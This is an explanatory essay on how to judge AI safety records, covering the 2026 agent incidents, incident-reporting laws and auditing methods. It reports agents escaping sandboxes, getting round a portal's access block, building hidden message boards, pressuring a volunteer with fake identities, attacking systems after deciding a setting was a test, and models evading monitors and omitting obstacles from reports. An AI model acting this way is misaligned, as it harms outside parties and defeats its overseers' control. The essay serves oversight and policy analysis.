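A net figure also hides who is harmed. If a chatbot saves a million people an hour each and helps a swindler take one pensioner's savings, the total may be positive even though the pensioner didn't benefit. A safety record should therefore list harms to people who never chose to use the system separately. It should also list deaths separately, because deciding how many saved hours offset a death is a moral choice that can't be settled with statistics.

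The right comparison depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether to use the pharmacy's assistant should compare four sick children with the assistant to six without it. The pharmacy should compare its assistant with a better one, such as one with a form that asks whether the weight is in kilograms or pounds. That question would have kept the fourth child well, and having two fewer sick children overall doesn't justify leaving it out.

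## Does the record carry over to other developers and to new models?

Suppose the pharmacy adds the question about kilograms and pounds, and a year passes without a sick child. That year is good evidence about the next one only if the model, the users, the tools and the safeguards stay much the same.

| What changes | At the pharmacy | What the clean year can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces it with a new version | Whether the new version asks for the weight as reliably |
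| Users | Nursing homes start to use the assistant | How it handles patients who take ten medicines |
| Tools | The assistant can now place orders | What happens when a wrong dose becomes a delivery |
| Safeguards | The chain removes a slow filter | How many errors the filter was stopping |

Vishwarupe and colleagues put the same idea in a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

A system's behaviour in use (B) depends on the model's weights (M), the software around the model (S), such as its instructions, memory and tools, and the context (C), which includes the users, their tasks and any human oversight. A safety record describes B for one combination of M, S and C, so you can't tell from it which of them caused a good result.

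For example, a pharmacy might use a model that names a dangerous dose in one conversation in 1,000, with a filter that stops 99% of those answers. Its customers would then see a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000. Customers of a second pharmacy that buys the same model without the filter would see them a hundred times as often, and the second pharmacy could not have predicted this from the first pharmacy's complaints.

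### Five developers with clean records

Clean records at several developers look like stronger evidence than one. Suppose that five developers have never had a certain disaster and that we can treat them as a random sample of all developers. If a share p of developers have the fault that leads to it, all five are free of the fault with probability (1 − p)⁵. The upper bound on p is therefore

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, or p = 45%

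So even with five independent and perfectly accurate records, the upper bound on the share of all developers with the fault is almost half. If the five developers are identical in this respect, they count as one and the bound rises to 95%. If their correlation is 0.5, the formula for effective sample size reduces them to 1.7 developers, and the bound is 83%.

Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire some of the same outside testers. A shared blind spot can weaken the evidence even more than a shared fault. If none of the five developers looks for a certain kind of failure, none of their records will show it, however often it happens.

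### The agent incidents of 2026

During hacking tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or permission to work together across tasks, but they found ways to get online and cooperate, and they searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but carried on because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found them.

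In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure their full abilities. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

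A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending for OpenAI. When the portal blocked access to certain information, the agent got around the block and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

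After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. A reviewer who checked a random 10,000 of the runs would have had a 64% chance of seeing none of the six. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on somebody else's system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

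The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. IST puts the total at 17. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also mentions a case at Meta, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company.

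In the best-documented case with a Google model, an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, told agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test in question. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

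| Case | Date of the event | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 11 August | 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
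| AISI's tests | No date given | AISI, from unusual network traffic | No date given | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | Not stated | No date given | Early August |
| Gemini agents, Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI | No date given | By 16 November |

The list is incomplete. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more on 16 September. California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 cases that showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but no court has tested that number.

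### Eighty-four days

OpenAI notified the Australian government of the Medicare breach on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. (The access happened on 18 June in the United States, which was already 19 June in Australia, so the gap is 83 days in a single time zone.) TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, which divides the delay into two parts:

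from access to discovery: 54 days

from discovery to notice: 30 days

The public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened, and Australia's prime minister ordered an inquiry into why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). For the first part of that delay, nobody was looking for a breach, and OpenAI found it only when it went back through billions of old training and test runs. The delay continued after OpenAI knew. The company's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the responsible agency first opened it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

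Such delays matter especially when developers replace their models every few months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it had known about the Medicare breach for three weeks, but a customer who checked the company's public record that day would not have found it. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, at most 88 days later. If serious incidents take 98 days to become public, the record of one version is still incomplete when the next one replaces it.

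### What the incidents had in common

According to IST, the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody monitored the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic's were connected by mistake, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the shared failure was the lack of monitoring.

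In early July, the public knew of no case in which an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic had broken into an outside organisation, although agents from both companies had already done so. Each company's clean record seemed to confirm the other's, but both were clean because neither company had been watching its tests closely enough.

A testing company can also cause incidents at more than one developer. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Anthropic's runs took place in an outside partner's test environment, and OpenAI has mentioned incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular that it considers separate from the Hugging Face breach. If one contractor works for several developers, one mistake in its set-up can expose all of their models to the internet. The resulting incidents would be evidence about the contractor as well as the models.

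Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, thinks the models are also part of the problem. He told Scientific American that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests something persistent, not a quirk of one company's training. The developers have a strong financial interest in fixing it but haven't managed to. IST asks whether the cases are a coincidence or a sign that several models have become capable enough at about the same time, but six incidents with overlapping causes aren't enough to tell.

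### Tests and customers' use

The break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the organisations in Anthropic's and Meta's cases all happened during the developers' own research or tests, not in customers' work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions in AISI's tests "do not reflect ordinary use". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, similarly told Scientific American that these systems hacked because people asked them to.

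That description fits the Hugging Face breach but fits the Medicare case poorly, because the agent there was researching health spending, which a customer might well ask for. However, that agent lacked some of the safeguards of public models, so the case doesn't show that a customer's agent would have done the same. AISI also found that some agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

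Reports from ordinary use up to December 2026 describe smaller events:

- Meta's own employees wrote more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by the company's agent, Muse. In one case it had read a private message in another app. Meta calls these isolated incidents.
- Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into the apps of employees at NewCore, one of whom had repeatedly told the agent not to act on its own. None of the attempts succeeded. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from such stories.

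Both come from Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, which repeats Reuters' reporting for the first. Trajectory Labs' experiment falls between a test and ordinary use, because an outside company ran the agents with instructions that no sensible customer would give.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind *Scheming in the wild*, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from 10.5 at the previous peak in March. Growth in the use of agents could easily explain this 8% rise.

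Some computer failures don't belong in this record. When outages hit Microsoft, a bank, an airline and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the investigations pointed to ordinary technical problems, and nobody has reported evidence linking the outages to AI.

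### What a record of chats leaves out

Most of the enormous published record of chatbots can't help us estimate the risk of a break-in. In the rule of three, n counts only the occasions on which the failure could have happened. A chatbot without tools can't enter anyone's server, so a billion clean chats of that kind add nothing to n. OpenAI's study of 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations left out the company's coding agent, Codex, so its main results don't cover much of the work in which an agent could do serious damage.

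A chat record can still contain hints of how agents might misbehave. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to score well without doing the task as intended, and ChatGPT's calculator hacking was a harmless form of the same behavior. Someone who saw it in ChatGPT could have guessed that a model with better tools might cheat in worse ways, but couldn't have used the rate of calculator hacking to estimate how often or how badly.

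The tasks also differ. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, and none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) = 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a task that some model had solved. The agents at Epoch's website were also attempting an impossible task. People mostly ask chatbots for things the chatbots can provide, so even a long record of chats contains little evidence about what a persistent agent does when it can't succeed.

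Safeguards matter at least as much. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the computers around it during the same hacking tasks. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, these attacks could become more than a hundred times rarer. We therefore can't infer much from the Hugging Face breach about whether ChatGPT is likely to break into companies, or from ChatGPT's clean record about whether the same model is safe without those protections.

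A hundredfold reduction can still leave a lot of cases. If 5% of very hard tasks led to an attempted break-in without safeguards, 0.05% would still lead to one with them. On a service that handles a million such tasks a day, that would be 500 attempts a day. Both the 5% and the million are invented, because nobody has published the real figures.

### The case for gradual release

Developers have long argued that releasing AI step by step makes it safer, because people who use a moderately capable model will expose its faults while the stakes are low, and the developer can then fix them before releasing a more powerful one. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) named "iterative deployment" as one of the foundations of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks.

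OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, contains a version of this argument. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools, partly to stop misbehaviour and partly to learn where the model's training needs to improve. The company also planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first. Even the head of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim in July, argued afterwards that AI safety needs openness and broad access rather than companies working in secret.

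Some events in 2026 support this view. Damage from the known incidents was limited, and OpenAI responded with changes that would have been hard to justify to its researchers a year earlier. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. On 20 September, a model in training got around the network restrictions again. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order.

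But Hugging Face's defences and the developers' searches of old test runs exposed these faults, not the public's use of ChatGPT. The order of events also counts against the argument, because a developer runs its most capable models internally long before it releases them, and they can have the weakest restrictions at that stage. In July, OpenAI ran its strongest models internally with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. Once OpenAI's employees start to use a new model, they can also give it access to internal code and messages.

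Early warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. MyJoyOnline reports that in September 2024 an earlier OpenAI model escaped its container to get an answer for a test, but stayed within the company's own systems. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, security staff began to close the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

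OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitors in its investigation, so they may be worse at detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has studied yet.

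### The case against

Critics of this argument doubt that small faults in today's systems prepare anyone for the next systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in November that the loss of control has so far occurred "in cyberspace" but could easily occur in financial markets. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast from someone whose company makes such agents, but it contradicts the assumption that the stakes will stay low long enough for developers to learn.

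The best evidence for the critics concerns OpenAI's *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which it runs agents. IST notes that, by OpenAI's account, the weakness that let a model out in a related internal case was not new. The sandbox had a clean record with earlier models because they stopped trying when they met the same obstacle. A more persistent model got out, although the sandbox had not changed.

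Greater capability doesn't always bring more misbehaviour, though. OpenAI has measured how its recent models differ. The entries for GPT-6.2 come from its safety report, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical commentary on that report:

| New version | Better or unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,000 simulated coding-agent tasks; harder to trick into harmful answers | Less likely to write down incriminating reasoning; can sometimes evade monitors when told to |
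| GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Similar results on most alignment tests | More likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports; less resistant to tricks, which OpenAI partly corrected; more signs of test awareness; better at evading monitors in some tests |

The halving of flags is the strongest measured support for the claim that safeguards improve. It comes from a large sample of the kind of work in which agents can do damage. But misbehaviour is flagged only if a monitor detects it. If a monitor had caught 90% of Sol's serious cases and only 45% of Astra's, the flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI found Astra's evasion largely in tests that told it to evade, so there is no evidence that detection fell that much in ordinary work. Still, the true improvement could be smaller than the fall in flags.

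Misbehaviour can also fall while undetected misbehaviour rises. Suppose the older model misbehaves seriously 100 times and monitors catch 95% of the cases, while the newer one misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 80%:

older model: 100 × 5% = 5 undetected cases

newer model: 50 × 20% = 10 undetected cases

If the newer model is also better at hacking, each undetected case could do more harm.

Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and concludes that if a more capable model only equals its predecessor's scores, developers are losing ground. OpenAI also lists test awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show. But if any good score could be explained by the model recognising the test, no score could count against Mowshowitz's view. Rates from real use are a better way to settle the question, and some of GPT-5.4's were better than GPT-5.2's while others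 were worse.

Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Its malicious software ran on 15 systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. A model that behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested can seem more dangerous in tests than it is in normal use, but it is still dangerous in the real world whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test.

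Attempts to make a new version safer can also introduce faults. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this came from training meant to help models resist *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. If so, the training introduced a kind of misbehaviour that nobody would have thought to look for in the older version's record.

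## Who can check the developers' figures, and what must they check?

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it. Outsiders also depend on developers for nearly every figure on how often AI systems misbehave in real use. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that require developers to report certain incidents, but none requires a developer to publish how often its systems cause harm.

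### What developers have to report

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it has extra rules for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of *critical safety incident* that these developers must report:

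1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

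A *catastrophic risk* is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder, assault or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

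New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows both, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The EU AI Act uses a broader term, *serious incident*. It covers deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for the developers who sign it. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants.

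| Law | In force | What developers report | To whom, and how fast | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Yearly anonymised totals, from 2028 |
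| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours | Yearly totals; redacted audit reports |
| EU, Article 55 and code | 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National authority, normally 15 days, 10 after a death | No duty to publish the reports |

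All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The earlier new date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

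California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by postponing its conclusion. But no deadline starts before somebody notices something. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 30 to tell the Australian government. If the breach had fallen under these laws, notice would have come at the latest after

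California: 54 + 15 = 69 days

New York: 54 + 3 = 57 days

instead of 84. Even an immediate report would have come 54 days after the event.

### Sixty sick children

Suppose a model update makes the pharmacy's assistant stop asking for children's weights. Over one weekend, 60 children become seriously ill from doses that are too high, and one of them dies.

In California, the developer would probably not have to report this. Nobody stole the weights, and the model didn't deceive its developer. More than 50 people were seriously injured, but the model didn't help with a weapon, do anything like a crime or evade anyone's control, and that would still be true if 6,000 children had become sick. The developer might have to report the death if forgetting a question counts as "loss of control", a term SB 53 doesn't define. The pharmacy has no duty under SB 53, because it hasn't trained a frontier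 model.

The result would very likely be the same in New York and Illinois, because their definitions are so similar. Their shorter deadlines apply only to incidents that must be reported.

The EU's rules cover more. Under the code of practice, a developer has 10 days to report a death after learning that its model was involved, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. But the pharmacy and the hospitals would know about the sick children before the developer did. The developer must also judge whether its model led to the harm, or is reasonably likely to have done so. That is fairly easy for a wrong dose, but much harder for a suicide after months of conversation. Article 73 might not help even after 2028, because if the assistant counts as a medical device, the provider would report the injuries mainly under the EU's separate law on medical devices.

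The break-ins of 2026 also fit the American definitions badly. The agent that entered the Medicare portal injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The break-in could count as the fourth kind of incident only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that this is why advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold.

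### What the authorities have published

SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to send its first yearly report to the governor and the legislature until 1 January 2027. Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to obtain them. New York and Illinois had no reports to publish in 2026 because their laws hadn't taken effect.

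The yearly reports may not help much in checking a developer's safety record. California and New York both require the authorities to anonymise and aggregate the information, and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar limits in Illinois. A reader may learn that there were three critical incidents in a year, but not which company's model was involved in each.

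Incident forms in California and New York need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The laws don't require the model's version, the number of people affected or how often people used the system in the same way. Either state's authority could request more, but it couldn't calculate a harm rate from the required information alone.

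Large developers must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries matter because the worst known incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies' research and testing. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing, while New York requires the office's agreement. The summaries are confidential in both states.

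Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. The report doesn't have to include figures from the previous model's use.

Both laws forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This rule would not normally cover a false figure for how often a chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm, although consumer protection laws might. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

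### California's recommendations of November 2026

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes. The resulting proposal, announced on 18 November, would require verification of much of what SB 53 now takes on trust (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

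The main proposals for the safety record are these, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes them:

- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Independent auditors would test models against standards set by the state, and the state would license the auditors.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
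- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

The state could also order a developer to shut down a model immediately, but only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its guidance, so each shutdown would add a documented case to the record.

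None of this is law yet, but legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, welcomed the report for the company. He had helped Ziosi and others write *Trust but Verify*, which urges California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

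The proposals cover only catastrophic risk. Unless legislators widen the definition, the shorter reporting deadline wouldn't apply to the 60 sick children, and their cases would still go unreported. The experts who made the proposals argue that having qualified auditors in place will make it easier to test for other harms later. That is plausible, because an auditor who can draw a sample and measure a grader's errors when checking for weapons risks can do the same when checking for wrong doses.

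### Four ways to check from outside

A report to an authority is still the developer's own account. Four groups of people can test such accounts:

| Route | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Documents, and logs if the law or the contract gives access | In Illinois, the developer |
| Evaluators placed inside companies | Possibly unreleased models, internal logs and safeguards | Depends on the agreement |
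| Researchers | Public chats, tests of released models, data that developers choose to share | Universities and grants, for the most part |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their own job shows them, including what the company hides | Themselves, if they lose their job |

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, but the final law doesn't. The draft delayed them until 2030 because the Assembly wanted to give the young auditing industry time to grow. California's two auditing laws of 2026 create a framework for independent verifiers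 and a register of auditors, but don't require developers to hire either.

An Illinois audit assesses compliance with the law, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer published and followed its safety framework, without checking any rate of misbehaviour. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state's authorities also receive the redacted version, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Under California's proposals, regulators would see the unredacted findings.

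An auditor whom the developer pays has a reason to be lenient, and fees aren't the only problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they will keep working together. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. New York already has a possible way to fund such audits, because large developers there share the costs of the office that administers the RAISE Act. If a similar levy paid for audits, no auditor would lose income by annoying one company.

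**Evaluators inside companies.** In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for third-party monitoring of AI developers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it. An evaluator who works inside a company could examine a model months before its release and watch agents while they run. Such access might have revealed the agents' improvised message board at OpenAI, or the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, before anyone was attacked.

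These commitments are voluntary, and their value depends on how much access evaluators have. METR said it had only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). An evaluator who sees only the tests the company selects knows little more than the public. To judge whether the pledges are meaningful, outsiders would need to know which logs evaluators can open without asking, whether they may publish findings the company dislikes, and whether the company can end the arrangement at will. California's proposals would require continuous outside assessment and sufficient access to the models.

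**Researchers.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act give researchers no right to see developers' data. Researchers can test released models and use public chats such as WildChat, although these are a poor guide to which model is safer. They can also rely on a developer's goodwill, as Transluce did for its simulated users. SB 53 provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it, and the November report suggests paying for it with a surcharge on auditors' fees. The cluster would give researchers computing power but not access to the conversations developers hold.

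**Whistleblowers.** An employee may know that a company left the worst week out of a report, which outsiders could not tell from the published figure. But SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger.

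Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update. If an employee's report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. The court can award the employee's legal fees.

An analyst who finds that the published figure understates how often a system gives bad advice about self-harm may not have this protection, because the figure doesn't concern a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could protect her if the company has broken another law.

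### An audit of one figure, step by step

Suppose a developer reports that, over three months, its chatbot named a medicine dose for a child without asking the child's weight in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The report covers 500 million conversations, which implies 100,000 cases. All the numbers in this example are invented. An auditor could check the reported rate in five steps.

**1. The auditor confirms the total traffic** by comparing the company's figure of 500 million conversations with records it keeps for other reasons, such as server counts and bills to business customers. These records show 800 million conversations. The missing 300 million reached the model through the API or came from business accounts. Leaving them out may be legitimate, but the reader has to know.

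**2. The auditor draws an independent sample.** The company could leave out bad conversations if it picked the sample, or delete them if it learned the auditor's choice early. So the company makes a list of all the conversations and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single entry. After receiving the fingerprint, the auditor draws random numbers and requests the matching conversations. The fingerprint can't show that the list was complete, so the first step is still necessary. The auditor draws two million of the 500 million conversations, and a separate sample from the other 300 million.

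**3. The auditor grades the sample again.** The company's grader flagged 400 of the two million conversations, which matches the published 20 per 100,000. The auditor's staff read all 400 and find that 300 are real cases and 100 are false alarms. A second grader with a lower threshold then flags 5,000 other conversations, and the staff find 150 real cases among them. The sample therefore contains at least 450 real cases.

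**4. Plant known cases.** Both graders may have missed some cases, so the auditor secretly adds 300 conversations with a known fault to the material that the company's grader processes. The grader catches 180 of them, or 60%. The 300 confirmed cases are therefore about 60% of the real total:

300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 cases in two million, or 25 per 100,000

The 95% interval is about 22 to 29, so the company's published figure of 20 is too low. A sample of 200,000 conversations with the same proportions would have given an interval of 17 to 36, so the auditor couldn't have rejected that figure.

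The planted cases need to be as hard to spot as real ones. If the grader catches 60% of the planted cases but only 40% of the real ones, the true rate is 37.5 per 100,000. Rewritten versions of real cases, especially ones that users reported and the grader missed, are better than examples the auditor makes up.

**5. The auditor compares the result with a forecast fixed in advance.** Before the model's release, the company had given the auditor sealed forecasts for this misbehaviour and 19 others. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4. The sealed list prevents the company from publishing only the favourable results or narrowing a definition after seeing them. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 is no cause for alarm, since that was OpenAI's median error. Forecasts that are consistently too low would suggest that the company's tests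 before release are too easy.

The audit also finds 40 cases per 100,000 in the 300 million conversations that the company had left out, after the same corrections. The result changes like this:

| Figure | Rate per 100,000 | Cases in three months |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 500 million conversations | 20 | 100,000 |
| After regrading and planted cases | 25 | 125,000 |
| With the other 300 million conversations | 31 | 245,000 |

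The grader's errors account for 25,000 of the additional cases and the missing traffic accounts for 120,000, so an auditor who checked only the grader would have missed most of them.

Even a perfect audit of this kind verifies only how often the chatbot misbehaved. It would miss the father who entered pounds instead of kilograms, for example. To count the children who fell ill, somebody has to compare the logs with reports from parents and hospitals.

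### Three objections

**Privacy.** People tell chatbots about their illnesses and affairs, and most never agreed to let a stranger read about them. The usual reply is that the auditor can work on the company's computers, with names removed, and take away only totals. In the example, people read 5,400 of the 500 million conversations, or about one in 93,000. Software processes the rest of the sample, and the planted cases contain no one's private information.

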